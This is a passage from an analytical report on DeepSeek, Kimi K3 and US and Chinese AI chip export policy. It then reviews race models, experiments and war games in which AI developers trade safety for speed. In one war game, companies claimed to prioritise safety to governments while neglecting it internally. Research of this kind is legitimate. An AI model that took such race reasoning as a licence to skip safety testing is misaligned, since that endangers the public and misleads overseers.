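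PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Amodei estimated DeepSeek trailed US models by seven to ten months and called the moment a temporary "crossover point". CSIS agrees that DeepSeek trailed and found only the lab's nationality surprising. The spending plans that large US technology companies announced after the crash support Amodei's view that the crossover was temporary.

The last step is a forecast that has not held up well so far. In 2026 Stoica and the US government's testers put China's lag at between two and eight months, which is not clearly longer than Amodei's estimate from January 2025. His forecast can still be right only if Chinese labs obtained more computing than the controls were supposed to allow, or copied what they lacked the resources to develop.

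Both camps include companies with money at stake. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reduced Amodei's case to a preference for all-powerful American AI over all-powerful Chinese AI. On the day its shares fell 17%, Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls and, as Business Standard reported, that China would need more Nvidia chips to meet demand for DeepSeek's services. Both statements suited a company hoping to sell more chips to China.

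A third group wanted to keep the controls and fix them. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls. CSIS concluded that even good controls could only slow China, and that their success depended on stopping large-scale smuggling and preventing Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from producing a workable substitute for Nvidia's chips. This is the most defensible of the early positions because it does not depend on R1 as evidence about a policy that had changed since DeepSeek's H800s went on sale.

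### Which chips DeepSeek held

DeepSeek's success would be an argument for better enforcement of the export controls if the company had trained on smuggled chips, but would strengthen the case against the controls if it had trained on a few legal ones. Published figures on the chips it used differ enormously.

| Who gave the figure | When | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for its final training run | December 2024 | About 2,000 H800s |
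| A commentary from China | Early 2025 | 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | January 2025 | 50,000 H100s |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy | January 2025 | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s |
| House Select Committee on China | April 2025 | Over 60,000 Nvidia chips |
| Unconfirmed minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting | 2026 | The equivalent of about 20,000 "H-series" chips |

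The smallest figure and the largest can both be right. DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Spread over 2,000 chips, that is

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{2{,}000} \approx 1{,}394 \text{ hours} \approx 58 \text{ days}$$

A lab that owned 60,000 chips could have used 2,000 of them for two months and the rest for experiments and customers. The size of the fleet therefore does not show whether DeepSeek told the truth about that run, though it does affect how much the whole project cost and whether the company broke the law.

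The high figures probably don't come from separate investigations. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduced a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already cited a guess by SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel of more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. Wang's claim, which Mercer and colleagues recorded, looks like the same number with every chip counted as an H100. SemiAnalysis published its own estimate in Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek Debates*. CSIS lists the four quantities that make up that estimate and notes that the estimate rests on anonymous industry sources. The quantities add up to 60,000, suspiciously close to the number in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The low estimate, which ChinaTalk also translated, came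 from people who described DeepSeek as careful about compliance.

Of the chips DeepSeek reportedly obtained, only the H100s would clearly have been illegal. DeepSeek's parent had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the export controls. CTV News reported that DeepSeek later acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work on R1, then using 512 H800s for 80 hours. The admission made headlines, but DeepSeek could have obtained those chips lawfully. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had also obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published documents that would settle the dispute.

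CSIS gives a reason to think smuggling mattered little for R1's base model. Chinese firms had no need to smuggle while they could legally buy chips almost as good as the H100. Large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024, after the rules tightened. Participants in eight networks later told The Information that each had completed sales to China worth more than $100 million.

Amodei drew a different lesson from the reported 50,000 chips in his essay. McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports that he saw DeepSeek's advances as a reason to keep the restrictions. If most of the company's chips were weakened versions, the controls probably had some effect, since a rich company free to choose would have bought the best ones. This argument is sound if SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the chips is roughly right, because three-fifths of the Hopper chips in it were weakened H20s.

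### DeepSeek's own account of the shortage

Liang told his interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence for the second reading because he said it months before R1, when he had no American audience to impress or investors to attract.

CSIS adds that Liang blamed US restrictions for Chinese firms needing two to four times as much computing as others to get the same results. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang gave the same numbers but explained them differently. He attributed one factor of two to model design and training methods and another to how efficiently Chinese labs used their data, neither of which concerns chip quality. If CSIS was relying on that interview, it misreported his explanation.

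Two years later, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reported that Liang attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing resources. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the US leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended its next fundraising partly because online reports of Liang's remarks had frustrated him, which suggests that the leak had some basis in fact.

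The minutes conflict with SemiAnalysis's estimate. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to 20,000 H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months, so it would have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that. SemiAnalysis had counted 20,000 H100s and H800s alone more than a year earlier. Its count included the parent company's machines, which may explain part of the difference. Liang was also asking investors for money to buy computers, so he had a reason to describe a shortage.

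The claim about a twentieth of the computing supports either reading, depending on what it means. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that labs' computing grows 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms add another threefold, or 13.8-fold in total. A lab with equally good algorithms but k times less computing than the leaders would then trail them by

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 13.8} \text{ years}$$

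For k = 20, that is 1.14 years, or about 14 months, within Liang's range. On this interpretation, compute explains the whole gap and the controls are working. But the claim could also mean that DeepSeek matched the leaders' results from 12 to 18 months earlier with a twentieth of the computing the leaders needed at the time. The usual progress in algorithms would have cut the requirement only three- to fivefold over that period. DeepSeek would then have been four to seven times more efficient than the trend, which would fit Brookings's reading.

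Liang reportedly wants to cut the gap to between three and six months. Under the first interpretation, if its algorithms were equal to those of US labs, DeepSeek would have to cut its shortfall from twentyfold to between twofold and fourfold. It could instead find better algorithms, but it publishes its methods, so US labs with more chips can adopt them.

Compute may not be the only limit, either. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing, so money had become a problem by 2026. In extracts from an unconfirmed transcript published by The Low Down (2026), Liang tells investors that the main gap was in high-quality labelled data and that the bottleneck was time rather than money or chips. In another answer he blames the cost of labelling. Liang may well have contradicted himself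 over four hours of questions, but these remarks make it harder to treat chips as the whole explanation.

### What would settle the argument

More strong Chinese models won't settle which reading is right, because both predict them. A reliable record of which chips each Chinese lab had, and when it got them, would help a great deal. If a lack of compute holds these labs back, their lag behind the US should shrink some months after they receive better chips and grow when supplies tighten. Labs that got H200s in 2026 should also have gained on labs that did not. If the Brookings reading is right, their lag should hardly change with chip supply, and Chinese labs should improve their efficiency faster than American labs.

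Huawei complicates any such test. The leaked minutes describe its newest AI systems as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, and production capacity as the main constraint. If Huawei can produce enough of them, US controls could stop mattering after working for years.

The House Select Committee on China, which favours tight controls, accepted in a later report that the restrictions had shaped Chinese models without stopping progress. It also found that Chinese AI still depended on Western supplies. Both findings fit the evidence better than the claim that the controls simply failed or simply worked.

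### What Washington did

If the shocks had driven policy, tighter controls should have followed them. Some did, but so did looser ones.

| Date | Step | Effect on China's access to chips | Time since the last shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | About 10 weeks after the R1 sell-off |
| July 2025 | H20 sales approved again | Looser | About 24 weeks |
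| January 2026 | Rule allowing H200 sales | Looser | About a year |
| June 2026 | Entity List additions still on hold | None | About 17 months |
| 22 July 2026 | White House accusation against Moonshot | None directly | 6 days after K3's release |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Tighter | 4 months |

The H20 requirement, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*, is the best candidate for an effect of R1. The House committee's report on DeepSeek cannot have caused the requirement, because it was published on 16 April 2025 and officials had told Nvidia of the requirement on 9 April, according to a company filing. The report stated that the administration was working to close the loophole for modified chips. R1 could have influenced both the report and the requirement. The H20 was also an obvious target, since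 the US had already closed the same kind of loophole in October 2023, before R1. And in April 2025 the US and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, so the administration may have wanted another way to hurt China.

The reversal is difficult to explain as a response to DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in Beijing in mid-July that the US had approved H20 shipments. By August Nvidia was selling the chips with a 15% export fee (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025, *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*). DeepSeek had not become less worrying in the three months between the ban and the reversal, and a fee doesn't make a chip less useful to a Chinese lab. In the meantime, the two governments had agreed a trade truce, and Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake.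 Diplomacy and lobbying both fit the timing, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

In January 2026, a year after R1, the administration went further and opened the way for sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the processing power of the H20, the chip the US had restricted ten weeks after the sell-off. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Exporters had to certify that the chips would not serve military users, and buyers could not give such users remote access. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that nobody could honestly certify this in China. He pointed out that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer, and that Chinese military institutions had since reportedly adopted its models.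 He wanted strict enforcement even if it ended H200 sales altogether.

The Entity List shows the same conflict between security officials and diplomacy. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report from 17 June 2026 that the administration had held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Axios's sources had given a different reason for the stalled draft rules, which was that officials worried about harming innovation. Both may be true. DeepSeek's fame could explain why it was approved for listing, but not why the other companies were. On the Reuters account, diplomatic caution then outweighed any alarm R1 had caused.

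Congress was more consistent. Mintz (2025) summarised the recommendations in the committee's April 2025 report, one of which was to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise" in advanced AI. To do this, the committee wanted agencies to monitor Chinese progress more closely, but also to promote AI innovation and adoption at home. The committee did therefore treat an adoption shock as a reason to deploy AI faster, though its recommendations were not binding.

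### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported his claims that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

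The accusation combines claims with different legal weight. A Chinese company that acquires GB300 servers breaks a clear rule, which a government memo had reaffirmed in May. Renting someone else's machines in Thailand was legally much less clear. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, had complained the year before that the controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. Distillation breaches Anthropic's terms of service but does not break chip export controls.

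If the claims are true, they restore much of the case for controls. K3's small lag is surprising for a lab with a severe shortage of computing, and restricted chips or copied answers could explain it. The claims are therefore convenient for people who defended the controls, which is a good reason to want shipping records or account logs. Anthropic had at least published numbers with its accusation in February. Until similar detail appears for K3, better algorithms remain a plausible explanation, and benchmarks may have overstated the model's ability.

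Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) noted that these measures could cut Moonshot off from American investors while it was seeking funds at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Huang, by contrast, praised open models such as Kimi and argued that shutting China out would only push it to build its own technology. Zhipu's existing data centre, which ran entirely on Chinese chips, supported his case. His argument is reasonable, though China was supporting domestic chips anyway, and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei while US policy on the H20 kept changing.

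### The remote-access rule and Megaspeed

The rule of 16 November 2026 dealt with the grey area. Tang reported that it requires overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a higher risk of diversion.

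K3 may have contributed, since Thailand is on the list and Kratsios had named it four months earlier. But the Megaspeed case explains more. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, before either shock, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Lawler's bill to cover remote access had also passed the House. The idea behind the rule was therefore well established before K3 became known.

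A scandal was probably the immediate trigger for the rule. Huang resigned the week before it appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. Bessent then publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, which is unusually direct evidence that diplomacy had been slowing enforcement. Yet the department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, so diplomatic concerns didn't always delay enforcement. Officials may have judged the domestic embarrassment worse than upsetting China, or they may have wanted something to bargain with.

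Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang's testimony weakens any argument about Chinese efficiency that assumes the chips stayed where US rules allowed them, although it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot received any.

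### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after K3, China proposed export controls of its own. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, Singapore, 2026) reported that the draft covered 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs. The draft exempted technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect the published weights of R1 or K3. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

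The timing has several possible explanations. Chinese models had become valuable enough to protect, Washington was threatening sanctions, and the two presidents were due to meet in November, when it would help Beijing to have a draft it could soften. K3 probably contributed to at least the first two.

The draft's limits on exporting finished Chinese models could affect the pace of releases more than American chip controls do. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A Chinese lab with a new model on the list could then need official approval before publishing the weights, and any delay would give its foreign rivals more warning than they had of R1.

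## Formal models and experiments: why a surprise might make rivals less careful

A US lab that learns weeks in advance of a strong Chinese model could use the time to test its own model or to rush it out, depending on what it gains by hurrying. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models in which several teams compete to finish a dangerous technology and each decides how careful to be.

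### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It has four rules:

- Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, which measures how fast it could build the first powerful AI if it took no precautions.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
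- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because they never finish.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

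The number μ sets how much ability counts compared with cutting corners on safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If μ is 5, a strong team can usually take every precaution and still win.

### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety level s. The follower can accept defeat, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can cut its own safety until it overtakes, which means going just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with probability of about s − Δ. So the follower stays behind as long as

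$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it goes up to that limit, or to complete safety if the limit is above 1:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a special case of a broader model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, and add that the follower's level is 1 − e times the leader's.

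Now suppose everyone believes the lead is 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. Then the follower releases a model that shows the lead is only 0.1. The leader's best choice drops to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader is less careful only because its rival is closer than it believed, since neither side's temperament nor the danger of the technology has changed.

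| Enmity | Leader's safety, lead 0.4 | Leader's safety, lead 0.1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0% in both cases |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 0% → 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% → 80% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60% → 90% |

These percentages are far too crude to be forecasts, but they show a pattern. In the model, a surprise changes nothing when there is little enmity. Once the leader is already compromising on safety, its safety is proportional to its lead, so cutting the lead to a quarter cuts safety to a quarter at any level of enmity. By Stoica's figures, the Chinese lag after Kimi K3 was roughly a third of what the industry had assumed. If months translated directly into capability, this rule would have US labs dropping two-thirds of their precautions, which ought to be easy to see.

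The example also doesn't explain why the follower would announce its strength. Had it kept quiet, the leader would have stayed at a safety level of 0.8, and the follower could have overtaken it with a level just under 0.7. Releasing cuts the follower's expected payoff from about 0.7 to 0.1. The leader's also falls, from 0.35 to 0.2. Real companies release AI systems because releases bring in users, revenue and investors, but in this formal model nobody earns anything before the race ends.

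### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare the public case with two others. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, no team knows even its own, which they thought was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
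|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is always the safest. Openness, where everyone knows everything, is safer than teams knowing only their own strength in the third row, but riskier in the second and fourth. When teams know only their own strength, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows everything, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close. As μ grows, it becomes rare for every team to be weak faster than it becomes rare for the top two to be close, which is why openness is riskier in the second and fourth rows.

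A public release moves a rival's capability from the table's private column towards its public one. But the table averages over every possible gap between rivals, including the many wide ones that let a leader be more careful. Adoption shocks are a biased sample of those gaps, because people rarely call it a shock when a rival turns out to be further behind than they thought. Even where openness is safer on average, a surprise like R1 is one of the cases where it increases risk.

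Publishing the weights may also add competitors, since other teams can build on them. With enmity and μ both at 1 and everything public, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

### Later models

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 beats team 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m\,(k_1-k_2)\right)}$$

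The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. When m is low, luck decides most of the race and cutting corners helps little, so a leader who discovers a close rival has less reason to do it. In the plotted case, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6.

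They illustrate both sides with history. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is the closest parallel to an adoption shock. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch he made it urgent, and following a failed attempt in December, the US put up its first satellite within four months of Sputnik. But secrecy also drove a race over long-range missiles. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets had hundreds, and the US built its own quickly. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. If the Soviets had disclosed their real number, that race might have slowed.

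The chatbot market looks like a race with a low m, meaning a less decisive one, because ChatGPT kept growing after R1 and several companies sell similar products. A race to build AI that takes over AI research could be much more decisive. In this model, labs that believe they are in that kind of race have more to gain from cutting corners, whatever happens in the chatbot market.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which each player can deploy a risky version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. They find that a tied race can be safer than one with a leader and a laggard. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have a real chance, it doesn't gamble while behind,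 and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

So a closer race need not reduce safety, but a bitter rival has to catch up completely. In 2025 and 2026 Chinese labs narrowed the gap but stayed a few months behind. That could be the worst position, because they are close enough that taking risks with safety might put them ahead, but too far behind to win without taking them.

Stafford and colleagues also show that better safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both players always use the most powerful version available when each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and never do so when the risk is above about 20%. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore move them from never using the most powerful version to always using it.

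*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also challenges the idea that information is dangerous. It models a race with no finish line between two firms. Each firm earns profits continuously, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

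If that risk is a constant λ, two tied firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by both racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where α − β is the rate at which their profits grow if both race. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the top speed. Restraint then pays if the yearly risk is above 10%. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of play that neither firm gains by leaving). When it is high, only restraint survives, and in between either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

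Restraint is harder to keep up when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. A surprise release may therefore do damage by giving competitors reason to wonder what other labs are hiding and to doubt that anyone is pausing. Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency about internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy may help in some conditions. These views are compatible, because learning that a rival is close makes a firm less careful, but a firm that can always see its rival's progress is never surprised and has less to fear from holding back.

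*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each new firm pushes the others towards speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they reduce the risk when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. A shock that draws in both new competitors and new investors would thus be worse than one that only enriches the existing labs. UChicago Harris (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, adds that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

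### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is a single winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI labs all deploy their models, so a careless lab matters even if it never leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by counting the loser's safety as part of the total. When winner and loser count equally and enmity is 0.5, each side's safety falls by a quarter in the version where nobody knows their own capability. This is because each firm bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Dropping the single-winner assumption therefore doesn't make firms more careful, although the lower stakes of a race with several winners might.

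The assumption that safety always slows a team down is more doubtful. Some precautions improve the product. Businesses want an agent that ignores an attacker's instructions, for example, and training a model to follow its user's wishes makes it both safer and more useful. Suppose precautions up to a level f cost no speed and only those above it do. The same reasoning as before then gives

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \max\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\; f+\Delta\right)\right)$$

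With f = 0.5 and enmity 0.5, the surprise in the worked example cuts the leader's safety from 0.9 to 0.6, instead of from 0.8 to 0.2 as before. Racing still reduces safety, but never below the level that pays for itself. The precautions most at risk are the ones customers never notice, such as testing for rare catastrophic misuse or waiting for outside evaluators.

Buyers and regulators are missing too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has a model in which the public sometimes finds out that a team is unsafe, and its products then earn nothing. Suppose a market is worth 4 per round, and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and shares the market in proportion to speed. Against a safe rival, the unsafe team earns 2.4 if it isn't caught. If it also played safe, it would earn 1, which is half the market minus a safety cost of 1. Playing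 safe is therefore the better choice for that round only if the public catches unsafe teams more than 58% of the time.

That is a high bar, and the DeepSeek episode suggests that detection doesn't always lead to punishment. DeepSeek's app was among the most downloaded AI apps of 2025 despite its exposed database. Regulators in Italy and South Korea did act, but mostly over privacy. A large company with business customers and a reputation to protect probably faces harsher punishment, so the model may exaggerate the danger for established US labs.

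### Experiments and war games

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment on racing that comes close to this setting, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited people through the website Prolific, paired them and put each in charge of a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

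The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. The player further ahead won 100, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe times a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The expected payoffs for someone who never changes their choice are:

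| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You always play Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| You always play Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| You always play Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| You always play Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At the lowest risk level, Unsafe is the better of the two policies whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, the better policy is to match the rival. Even with a 90% chance of losing everything, playing Unsafe against an Unsafe rival yields a slightly higher expected payoff than playing Safe and being left behind.

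The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. People played Unsafe about as often at 60% risk as at 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then devised a further analysis, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When a player had just played Safe in a level race, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next by 80% to 90%. Since the payoffs reward matching the rival, this is roughly what a sensible player would do.

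The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The evidence that players copy a careless rival is therefore stronger, but both results still need a new experiment designed to test them.

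Online participants also lack the colleagues, lawyers and months to decide that lab executives have. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas the formal models assume a shared disaster. And players saw each other's progress after every round, so nobody discovered halfway through that a rival was much closer than they had thought. None of the experiments or war games described here tested the effect of such a discovery, though researchers could do so fairly easily by hiding progress and then revealing it to a random half of the pairs.

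Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. The models often recalled the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. The models' play is therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave.

War games use better-informed players but measure less. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, and they act in secret each turn. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI or were training to. Three facilitators then listed the patterns they remembered.

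The study reports that the companies in the game usually ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which counts against the single-winner assumption. But the facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the study, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. There was no comparison group without competition. The gap between what companies told governments and what they did internally suggests that a lab's internal test records may be a better place to look for signs of reduced care than its public statements.

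### Measured evidence from structural biology

The strongest evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compares 20,434 structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores each structure on objective measures of how well it fits the experimental data.

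Their difficulty was that important proteins attract more competitors and might also be harder to solve. They estimated each protein's potential from facts known beforehand, such as its type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it, then compared proteins near the top of that scale (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

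Controlling for the size and complexity of the protein hardly changed the result. Among proteins studied by the same lead scientist, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. So part of the quality gap reflects who works on the famous proteins, but most of it remains.

The best check compares other scientists with a federally funded group whose job is to fill gaps in the database. The group publishes only about 20% of its structures in journals, against more than 80% for other scientists, so it has less reason to race. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's potential in this group than among the racing scientists, whereas the two declines should have been equal if important proteins were simply harder to work on. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told that a project was very competitive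 said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

As at AI labs, quality checks take time, the first to finish gets most of the reward, and outsiders may not notice a skipped check. The parallel is weaker in other ways. These scientists usually can't see their rivals' progress, so the study measures the effect of expecting competition, not of sudden news about a rival. Poor structures also do limited harm, and later teams recover most of the lost quality, though Hill and Stein put the cost of that repeat work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can also fix many faults after release, but it can't recall published weights or undo the harm from a model that has already helped someone build a weapon.

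### Predictions for AI labs

If the race models are right, a surprise that shows a rival is close behind should lead the front-running labs to release earlier than planned. The labs should be reacting to news about capability, so R1 and Kimi K3 should have this effect. Sora and Muse should not, because competitors learned little from them about the state of the technology. If labs hurried just as much after Muse, fear of losing users would be a better explanation than any of these models.

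If the race models are right, we should also see labs test less, keeping the tests that improve products and cutting those that take weeks and matter only for rare disasters. An early release with a full set of tests would be evidence against those models, in which labs gain speed by giving up safety. It would be consistent with a lab having a finished model waiting.

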